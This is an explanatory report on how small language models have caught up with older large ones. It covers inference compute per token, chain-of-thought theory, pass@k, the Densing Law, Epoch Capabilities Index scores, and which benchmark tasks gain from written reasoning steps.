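# Small Models and Reasoning-Heavy Inference: How Much They Gain and on Which Tasks

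## Small models, reasoning models and how gains are measured

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a neural network to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The numbers the network learns in training are called parameters, and a model's size is its number of parameters. For years developers improved models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text.

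Two developments have weakened the link between model size and ability. Small models, defined here as those that run on one consumer graphics card (up to about 40 billion parameters), now reach scores that once required far larger models. Developers also now train models to reason at length before answering, which raises scores a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Headline scores usually combine these two effects with a third, the amount of computation a model spends on each answer.

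In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and its parameters are adjusted after each batch to make the right token more probable. Later stages of training shape how it answers. Instruction fine-tuning (IFT) uses questions with direct answers and no long reasoning. Distillation trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems and rewards answers that pass an automatic check. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model writes a long one because of its training, not just its prompt. Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the long chain on or off without changing the parameters.

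### What a token costs

Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token the network processes. If each operation counts as one FLOP, generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived this estimate from the structure of the network in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token because it also needs a backward pass through the network to find each adjustment, which takes about twice the computation of the forward pass.

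In mixture-of-experts models, only the active parameters count towards computation, because these models divide much of the network into blocks and send each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters and activates 22 billion per token. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a paper on using small models to choose between listed options, calculates that each token therefore requires 44 billion FLOPs. The model still needs enough memory to hold all 235 billion parameters.

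The computation behind an answer is then about 2 × active parameters × tokens written. A 3-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens uses 2 × 3 billion × 10,000, or 60 trillion FLOPs. A 30-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000 tokens uses the same amount. A small model that reasons at length can therefore use as much inference-time compute (computation used while answering) as a model ten times its size that answers briefly.

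*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns that the rule is less accurate for long outputs. Attention, the part of the network that compares each new token with all the earlier ones, needs more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives this extra compute, relative to the basic 2 FLOPs, as the context length divided by twelve times the network's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). For a width of 3,000, attention adds about 28 percent to the basic compute at the 10,000th token and about 280 percent at the 100,000th. Many newer models use forms of attention that need less compute, so these figures are closer to an upper estimate for them. In the example above, though, the small model probably does a little more computation than the large one.

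### Why writing steps adds computation

A token passes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones, which limits how many consecutive steps fit into one pass. Suppose someone shuffles five cups with a hundred swaps and asks where the ball is. A model that must answer immediately has to work through all the swaps in one pass, but if it can write down the ball's position after each swap, it needs to work out only one swap at a time. This is because each written token triggers another pass, and later passes can read what earlier ones produced.

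Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formalized this for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a chain of thought, a transformer's depth limits how many serial steps it can perform; writing T tokens raises the limit to T. The researchers also trained small transformers on four artificial tasks. One of these, modular addition, splits into parts that a network can compute in parallel, so a shallow network can learn it without written steps. The other three appear to require serial steps: combining permutations (the general form of the cups problem), repeated squaring, and evaluating logic circuits. On those tasks, networks without a chain of thought needed great depth or failed, while networks with one succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

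The number of steps the model writes also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a chain of thought adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds a clear new ability if it grows in proportion to the input's length.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) tested whether a chain of thought helps only because it gives the model extra passes, by replacing the chain with meaningless repeated tokens such as dots. On certain artificial tasks the dots worked as well as real steps, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. But in theory dots add less power than a written chain, because they do not record intermediate results for later passes to use.

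These proofs concern what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, and do not show whether training will find them. Extra passes also cannot supply a fact that is missing from both the parameters and the prompt, unless the model can derive it from information it does have.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Another way to use computation is to try the same question many times. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 5 percent success rate, 50 attempts all fail with probability 0.95^50, about 7.7 percent, so pass@50 is about 92 percent.

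In practice, researchers do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting the measured success rate into the simple formula gives values that are too low on average. The paper instead estimates pass@k by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

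The calculation applies to one question at a time. A model might score 5 percent on a test because it always solves one question in twenty and never solves the others. Fifty attempts would then leave its score at 5 percent. Real tests fall between this case and one where the model has the same chance of solving every question. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, collected 80 answers from each of 20 model configurations to each of 120 competition mathematics questions. The median configuration scored 56 percent with one attempt and 82 percent with 80. If it had had a 56 percent chance on every question, six attempts would have raised its score above 99 percent.

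A correct answer among many attempts helps only if there is a way to identify it. A verifier is anything that can tell right answers from wrong ones, such as an answer key, a test suite for code, a proof checker or a trained scoring model. In the same experiment, the configuration with the best single-attempt accuracy was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It scored 75.6 percent with one attempt, and over 80 attempts it answered 91.7 percent of the questions correctly at least once. Choosing the most frequent answer gave a score of only 78.3 percent, and choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability gave 65.8 percent, less than a single attempt. A model with a high pass@k can therefore produce correct answers to many questions, but a user without a verifier may receive far fewer of them.

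### Four ways to compare two models

Which model is better depends on what we hold equal. The numbers in this table are invented, assuming that both models were pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, that the cost of later training is negligible, and that a provider charges $0.10 per million tokens for the small model and $0.40 for the large one.

| Setting | Training compute (FLOPs) | Tokens per answer | Compute per answer (FLOPs) | Price per answer | Score |
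|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, direct answers | 1.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 | 6 trillion | $0.0001 | 40% |
| 3 billion parameters, long reasoning | 1.8 × 10^23 | 10,000 | 60 trillion | $0.0010 | 60% |
| 30 billion parameters, direct answers | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 60 trillion | $0.0004 | 55% |

At equal size, long reasoning beats direct answers by 20 points. At equal inference compute, the small reasoning model beats the large direct one, 60 to 55. At equal price, $0.0004 buys only 4,000 tokens from the small model, and if it scores 50 percent when cut to that length, the large model wins. Equal training compute would mean stopping the large model's training after 1 trillion tokens. If it then scored 35 percent, even the small model's direct answers would beat it.

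Comparing models of equal size is useful when hardware limits which models someone can run. One measure for this comparison is capability density, which is the size of the reference model that would match a model's score, divided by the model's actual size. Comparing models with equal training compute is more useful to a developer with a fixed budget. Researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to give the same improvement.

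The cleanest equal-size comparison switches thinking on and off in a model with the same parameters. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. Accuracy rose from 53.0 percent with thinking off to 77.1 percent with it on, and the thinking mode accounts for the whole gain because nothing else about the model changed. However, the average answer also became about 4.5 times as long, growing from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens.

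*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared two models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, by letting them attempt questions repeatedly at equal inference compute. On the mathematics set MATH, the smaller model, with more attempts, always solved more questions for a given number of FLOPs. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the larger model was almost always the better use of compute. Brown and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, so the smaller model's advantage on MATH assumes a perfect verifier.

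Small models do not always need less computation, either. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3.5 models on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 21.5 percent. A version with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, scored 67.5 percent with answers 4.4 times shorter. The smaller model therefore used about 2.3 times as much computation per question by the 2-FLOP rule. Du and colleagues picked questions on which answer lengths vary widely, so an ordinary test would probably show a smaller gap.

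Price follows computation only loosely. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) found that average prices for Alibaba's Qwen3 models were proportional to parameter count to within 6 percent. But *LLM-as-Jev* reports that the hosting company Fireworks charges the same rate for all dense models (those without experts) of 4 to 16 billion parameters, unless it lists them individually. The smallest of these therefore cost up to four times as much per FLOP as the largest. Providers also charge more for generated tokens than for prompt tokens. A network can process prompt tokens together but must generate new ones one at a time, and during generation memory speed limits the hardware more than arithmetic does. For a 4-billion-parameter model, *LLM-as-Jev* estimates that thinking multiplied the FLOPs of a decision by 2.3 to 4.4 and its price by 6.5 to 15.

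List prices can be a poor guide to what a query costs. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routing requests between models, Qwen-3.5-9B had the same input price as OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and a lower output price, but cost 29 percent more per query. Qwen split the same prompts into about twice as many tokens and wrote longer answers.

### Kinds of task and the tests that recur

Repeated attempts are more useful when a program can check the answer, as it can for mathematics problems with known results and code with tests. Such checks also let developers train with automatic rewards. Essays and lesson plans cannot be checked this way, so their scores depend on human or model judges, whose preferences may shift with the order or length of the answers.

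A model can derive some answers, such as the sum of a series, but must have memorised others, such as a minor official's date of birth. Extra reasoning can do little for the second kind, which depends on parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in the model's parameters rather than looked up. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, used a similar division when they compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on seven benchmarks. They divided the gain in percentage points by the multiple by which generated tokens increased. This ratio was highest on competition mathematics and low on tests that they classed as knowledge recall, although those tests are hard by academic standards. Some of the ratios may be low because the models already scored well without reasoning and had little left to gain.

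Tasks also differ in length. A short question takes one or two steps, but in a longer task, such as fixing a program or searching the web, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The answer format changes what a score means. Random guessing among four options gets 25 percent with one attempt and a pass@10 of 94 percent, so pass@k on multiple-choice tests shows very little about a model's ability. Open-ended questions, where the model must produce the answer itself, mostly avoid this problem.

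Four benchmarks come up repeatedly:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a high-school competition with 30 questions a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, most of which call for both specialist knowledge and reasoning.
- LiveCodeBench collects recent programming-contest problems and runs the submitted code against tests.
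- SimpleQA asks short factual questions with a single agreed answer, to see what a model knows without looking anything up.

AIME and GPQA Diamond are small enough for chance to matter. Each of AIME's 30 questions is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model with a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly would typically score about 9 points above or below 50 percent if it attempted each question once. On GPQA Diamond, the typical deviation is about 3.6 points. Averaging over many attempts reduces this noise, but 30 questions still cannot represent all of mathematics.

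## How small models came to match older large ones

Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023, and the largest had 65 billion parameters. Llama 3 followed fourteen months later, and its smallest version had 8 billion. The smaller model scores 116 on a general index of ability from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and the larger one scores 110, although their margins of error overlap. Neither had any training in long reasoning, so the smaller model's lead must come from other changes, mainly in pretraining.

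### More and better training text

A model's loss is lower when it assigns a higher probability to the correct text, so lower is better. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, describe the loss with a standard formula, a/N^α + b/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. A developer can lower the loss by enlarging the model, which shrinks the first term, or by training it on more text, which shrinks the second.

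Suppose both exponents are 0.3, and both terms equal 0.20 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. These constants are invented, but 20 tokens per parameter is roughly the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found best for a fixed training budget. Training the model on 20 times as much text lowers the second term to 0.08 and the total from 0.40 to 0.28. At the old ratio, a model would need about 23 billion parameters to reach 0.28. Training the 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.9 times as much computation as training that larger one, but generating each token takes less than a third as much. However, even unlimited text would leave the first term at 0.20, which is the total loss of a 70-billion-parameter model at the old ratio.

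Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. Recent ones used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The Llama models are a more extreme case. Xiao and colleagues put the training text at 1.4 trillion tokens for the first generation and 15 trillion for Llama 3, which works out at about 22 tokens per parameter for the 65-billion-parameter model and nearly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter one. By the 6-FLOP rule, the smaller model took about 1.3 times as much computation to train as the larger one, though it took less to run.

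The quality of the training text also improved. Raw web pages contain duplicates, advertising and filler, and a small network has little capacity to spare for imitating them. Developers now delete duplicates and use classifiers to select pages that resemble good reference material. They also have larger models write synthetic data, such as textbook passages and worked exercises, an approach central to Microsoft's Phi models. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the progress in small models to larger and cleaner training sets, without measuring how much each contributed. One risk of synthetic data is that a model writing practice exercises may produce questions very similar to those in benchmarks.

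### Distillation, experts and low precision

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that came next in the text. In distillation during pretraining, a large teacher model can supply its probability for every possible next token, so the student also learns which other tokens would have fitted almost as well. In pruning, developers remove the layers or neurons of a large model that seem to matter least and then train what remains, often with the original model as teacher.

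Both methods produce useful small models, but the evidence that these models use parameters more efficiently is weak. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger ones they were made from, including three made from Llama-3.1-8B and two from Google's Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B performed better for its size than the larger model. The researchers suspect that the others did not get enough training after compression. Their comparison does not show whether a compressed model beats one of the same size trained from scratch, which is what someone with limited memory would want to know.

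Mixture-of-experts designs save computation but not memory. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, activates about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. By the 2-FLOP rule, it needs about a tenth as much computation per token as Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from the same month that uses all its parameters for each token. The Qwen model scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index.

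Storing weights at lower precision saves memory. Developers usually release parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, has 32 gigabytes, enough for at most 16 billion parameters at that precision. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, a process called quantization, shrinks the 32-billion-parameter model to 16 gigabytes and leaves room on the card for the text the model is working on. Quantization usually makes a model slightly less accurate, but it lets a given card hold a larger one.

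These causes are hard to separate because developers change several at once. The review *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that data, architecture and hardware interact, and that the field lacks consistent measures of efficiency.

### The Densing Law

Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest proposed capability density as such a measure. Its reference models all follow the same recipe but differ in size and amount of training text.

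The researchers first trained six small models, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on the text used for their own group's MiniCPM-3-4B. They trained each size several times, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then measured the loss on benchmark answers only, including reasoning steps that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for this purpose, and fitted the formula above to the results.

Models this small mostly score near chance on the benchmarks, so their results can't be used to work out how loss relates to scores. For this second step, the researchers used larger MiniCPM-3 models and partly trained versions of them. They fitted an S-shaped curve that starts near the chance score and levels off near the maximum. A curve fitted to models below 4 billion parameters also predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions.

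The calculation then runs backwards, from a model's score to a loss, and from that loss to the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach it. This number is the model's effective size, and density is effective size divided by actual size. A 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model. The first Llama models had densities below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open models of 2024 but not one of the densest.

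Xiao and colleagues calculated densities for 29 open models released since early 2023, using five benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH, and two sets of short programming problems. They then fitted a line to the highest densities over time:

ln(maximum density) = A × days + B, with A ≈ 0.0073

The doubling time is ln 2 / 0.0073, or about 95 days. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, extends the set to 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

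If density doubles every 3.5 months, it doubles 3.43 times in a year and grows by a factor of about 10.8 (2^3.43). The size needed for a fixed score then falls about elevenfold, from 70 billion parameters to 6.5 billion. With a doubling time of 95 days, less than two weeks shorter, it falls fourteenfold, to 4.9 billion. Both calculations assume that the 70-billion-parameter model was as dense as the best models of its day. If it was less dense, a small model could match it sooner.

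Hardware adds little to this trend. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 2.1 years. Including that growth would shorten the doubling time for the effective model size that a fixed-price chip can run only slightly, to about 88 days.

### Problems with the law

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the measured rate depends on the benchmarks. Four of their five tests involve logic, mathematics or code. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found essentially no gain per parameter over time on obscure facts, so the law cannot hold for every kind of ability.

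Effective sizes are also extrapolated far beyond the reference models used to fit the loss formula. A density of 3 gives Gemma-2-9B an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model. The comparison also fixes the reference model's training data at 1 trillion tokens, so some of the measured density comes from longer training. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens may reach a loss that the reference model could match only at enormous size, or not at all. Near that limit, and near the top of a benchmark, a small difference in scores becomes a large difference in effective size.

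Contamination, meaning test questions or near copies in the training data, could also inflate the trend. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit it by using only base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages, because instruction data sometimes resembles the tests. But many developers now mix instruction data into pretraining, and newer models have had more chances to train on material about older benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues also took scores from developers' reports where they could.

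Using base models keeps later reasoning training out of the trend, but it also means the law does not describe the finished models people use. For reasoning models, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing parameters with inference FLOPs, so that a small model would get no credit for matching a large one by writing ten times as much.

### How far one graphics card trails the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared finished models that run on a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, with the best models of any kind. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used GPQA Diamond, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, a combined index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models.

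Individual scores in Epoch AI's data illustrate such a lag. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a reasoning model from the Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent seven months earlier, in December 2024. On LMArena, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 was rated 1,382, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 (1,367) and o1 (1,398).

Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. The results for Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, are consistent with this warning. Phi-4 scored 57.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 31 percent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On LMArena, however, it was rated slightly lower, at 1,258 against GPT-4's 1,275, a gap at which voters would prefer GPT-4 about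 52 percent of the time. Phi-4's large lead on GPQA Diamond therefore did not carry over to general use. This could have happened without tuning for the benchmark, since most LMArena voters are not asking graduate-level science questions.

*How far behind are open models?* provides broader evidence, comparing open models of all sizes with closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Part of the difference may arise because the private tests cover other skills, but one would also expect a wider gap on private tests if developers tune their models to public ones.

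Epoch AI's list of findings on open-weight models includes no later figure for consumer cards. Its newer results cover open models of any size, and most of the best ones are far too large for one card. In an October 2025 analysis, open models trailed closed models by about three months. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

### Small models on the Epoch Capabilities Index

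The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a technique borrowed from educational testing, in which each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. Epoch AI estimates all these values together and rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150. It requires at least four informative benchmark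 scores for each model.

Only differences between scores have meaning. As a rough guide, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Any tuning of models to the underlying benchmarks also affects the index, and a model that is very good in only one field may get a low score.

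The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | Parameters | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 109.7 | 101.7–114.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not published | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 116.3 | 108.7–119.3 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 131.0 | 125.3–132.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | not published | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
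| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | 142.4 | 139.1–144.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 35 billion (3 billion active) | 145.0 | 142.1–148.1 |

Phi-4 probably passed the original GPT-4 within 21 months of GPT-4's release, though their uncertainty intervals overlap. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but Epoch AI's data on consumer GPUs lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters. If that is right, Phi-4 has less than a hundredth as many. Sixteen months after Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B matched o1, and Qwen 3.6 was probably ahead of o1.

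The index also allows a rough update of the consumer-card lag. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has the highest score of any model listed at under 40 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass that score, in April 2025, so the lag is about 12 months. Across Qwen's interval, the lag ranges from about 8 to 16 months. The central estimate for Gemma 4 31B is about 15 months. Small models may therefore have fallen slightly further behind since 2025, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure, and Epoch AI's earlier estimate used other measures.

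These models differ in reasoning as well as size. Phi-4 answers without a long chain of thought, while Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 both have thinking modes. When fitting its trends, Epoch AI simplifies by counting every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. But Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model from March 2025, had no reasoning training and scores 127.7. Mistral then added reasoning training to it to make Magistral Small, which is the same size and scores 134.2.

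The difference is similar for Qwen3-235B, whose July 2025 thinking version scores 144.8 and whose direct-answer version scores 139.0. Reasoning thus added about 6 points in both cases. If it added as much to Qwen 3.6, it would account for a little under half of that model's 14-point lead over Phi-4, and the rest would come from better pretraining, other post-training and a larger total size. This split is only a rough estimate, because it rests on two pairs of models and the effect could be larger in newer ones.

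### How fast the training compute for a fixed ability falls

The Densing Law tracks model size, which can fall while training compute stays the same or rises, as it did between the two Llama models. Researchers also estimate what is often called catch-up algorithmic progress, the rate at which the training compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. Their estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

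The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, used a different approach and got a result consistent with earlier estimates. It models capability as k × log(training compute) + b, where b is the quality of the training methods. The paper estimates k by comparing Llama models of different sizes within the same generation, and counts any later rise in b as algorithmic progress. The estimate of k is based on only 12 models, and the result is very sensitive to the value of k.

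A more direct method is to pick a score, find the first model that reached it, and track how the least training compute needed to reach that score falls over time. The Rosetta Stone paper applies this method in an appendix and reports annual reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but considers these estimates unreliable. Applying the same method to models from 2023 to 2025, with compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from Artificial Analysis, gives a median annual reduction of about 16-fold and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. Estimates for individual score levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold.

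That spread is a reason to distrust any single number. The direct method always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so one estimate that is too low can set the trend by itself. The trend also depends heavily on which model reached a score first. At one score level, it starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute about a week later, too soon for better training methods to account for the whole difference.

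The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The threefold estimate leaves out fine-tuning and reasoning training, which have raised scores a great deal since 2023, so it is probably too low for finished models. The direct method includes those gains but probably overstates the saving. It leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use for each answer, and it doesn't adjust for newer models having had more chance to be tuned to the benchmarks.

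Compute comparisons can also leave out the compute spent on teacher models. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with roughly a tenth of the training compute, and even the base versions scored about the same. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level would fall about 40-fold a year. But part of the saving came from switching from a dense model to a mixture of experts, which Alibaba can do only once. Alibaba also used Qwen2.5 models to write part of the new model's training text, and the tenfold figure excludes the compute used to train those models and generate that text.

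## Which benchmarks rose, from chain-of-thought prompts to o1

Before developers trained models to reason at length, users could get a model to write out its working, in a short chain of thought, with a prompt such as "think step by step". Comparing the same model's answers under that prompt and under an instruction to answer immediately shows which tasks benefit from written steps, because the parameters stay the same.

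For *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that reported scores both with and without a chain of thought, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. On average, chain of thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking where an object ends up, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Scores across these three groups rose from 45.5 to 56.9, while scores on all other tasks rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

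Several of the exceptions among those other tasks involve hidden calculation. One spatial puzzle about following directions mostly requires counting steps. Each question in a set of moral questions in MMLU covers two separate scenarios, so the model has to combine two simple verdicts into one answer.

Researchers are more likely to publish a prompting method's successes than its failures, so the averages may be too high. Sprague and colleagues therefore also tested 14 models themselves on 20 datasets. The table gives their average scores in percent, with separate columns for two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

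| Kind of task | 14 models, direct | 14 models, with steps | Llama 8B, direct | Llama 8B, with steps | Llama 70B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 16.0 | 47.8 | 24.9 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 34.8 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 74.1 | 82.4 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 84.2 |

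In soft reasoning tasks, such as reading comprehension and solving murder mysteries, the model draws conclusions from ordinary language. Scores on these tasks rose only slightly, even though the models still got about 40 percent of the questions wrong and so had room to improve.

The mathematics average understates the gain because it includes GPQA. Every model scored near chance on GPQA with either prompt, including models that do far better in other evaluations, so those results are hard to use. Without GPQA, the average gain in mathematics is about 37 points.

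When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote out its steps, it scored well above a Llama model nearly nine times its size that answered directly in mathematics, and slightly above it on symbolic tasks. On commonsense questions, it was still 11 points behind.

The small model probably also needed less computation than the large one. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the small model scored 85.4 percent when it wrote out its steps, and the large model scored 37.0 percent when it answered immediately. The small model wrote about 830 characters before its answer, or roughly 200 tokens. For a 100-token question, the small model would use about 5 trillion FLOPs to read and solve it, and the large model would use about 15 trillion to read and answer it.

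A prompt cannot give a model skills it lacks, though, so better training had to come first. On the harder problems in MATH, writing out steps raised Llama 2 7B's score only from 4.0 to 4.2 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size but a year newer, rose from 13.8 to 47.2 percent.

### The equals sign

MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro cover many subjects, from algebra to law. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and answers to find out which questions benefited from a chain of thought. Checking only whether the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign worked as well as the whole classifier.

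GPT-4o scored 4.2 points higher on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning steps. Questions with an equals sign made up 10 percent of the test and accounted for 2.4 of those points, so the gain was about 23 points on those questions and 2 on the rest. On MMLU-Pro, such questions made up 44 percent of the test and accounted for 17.1 of the 17.7 points gained, or about 39 points on those questions and 1 on the others.

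Across the 14 models, the share of the MMLU gain that came from such questions ranged from 10 to 100 percent, with a median of about 62 percent, so the paper's figure of up to 95 percent is close to the top of the range. The share was more consistent on MMLU-Pro, where the median was about 89 percent.

A subject can involve more calculation than its name suggests. Business was one of the subjects that gained most on MMLU-Pro, rising from 44 to 68 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, because many of its questions involve calculations with money. The equals-sign test is better for explaining gains than for predicting them, because it uses the model's answer as well as the question and so partly sorts questions by whether the model calculated.

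Sprague and colleagues also tested which gains outside mathematics and symbolic tasks were statistically significant. They compared results for 14 models on 13 datasets, and only 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a significant benefit. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU or MMLU-Pro and another 10 were on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions are designed to break down into parts.

Multiple-choice formats do not explain the small gains elsewhere. On BiGGen Bench, which asks for free-form responses that another model grades, planning the response first raised the average share of good responses only from 71.5 to 72.3 percent.

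### Planning and execution

A chain of thought could help a model plan a solution or carry it out. Suppose a reported attendance of 48 overstates the true number by 20 percent. Planning is working out that 48 must be divided by 1.2, and execution is doing the division, which gives 40.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution by having models write the plan as a formal specification, either a short Python program for word problems or a list of statements in formal logic for logic puzzles. In one version, the model answered directly from the plan, and in another, it worked through the plan step by step. In a third, a Python interpreter executed the plans for word problems exactly, and a theorem prover did the same for logic puzzles.

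The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's results in percent. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. ContextHub and FOLIO test logic, and the ContextHub column is for its easier deductive questions.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
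| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then external program | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

Having a plan raised accuracy by only about 3 points over answering directly. On GSM8K, working through the plan in writing added another 52. Most of the benefit therefore came from execution, which fits the theory that written steps let a transformer carry out more operations in sequence. The theory also explains why tasks with several easy steps, such as looking up one fact and then another, gain little, since no step requires much computation.

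The external program did much better than written steps on GSM8K-Hard and ContextHub. Models make mistakes when they multiply large numbers in text, which a Python interpreter avoids. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers.

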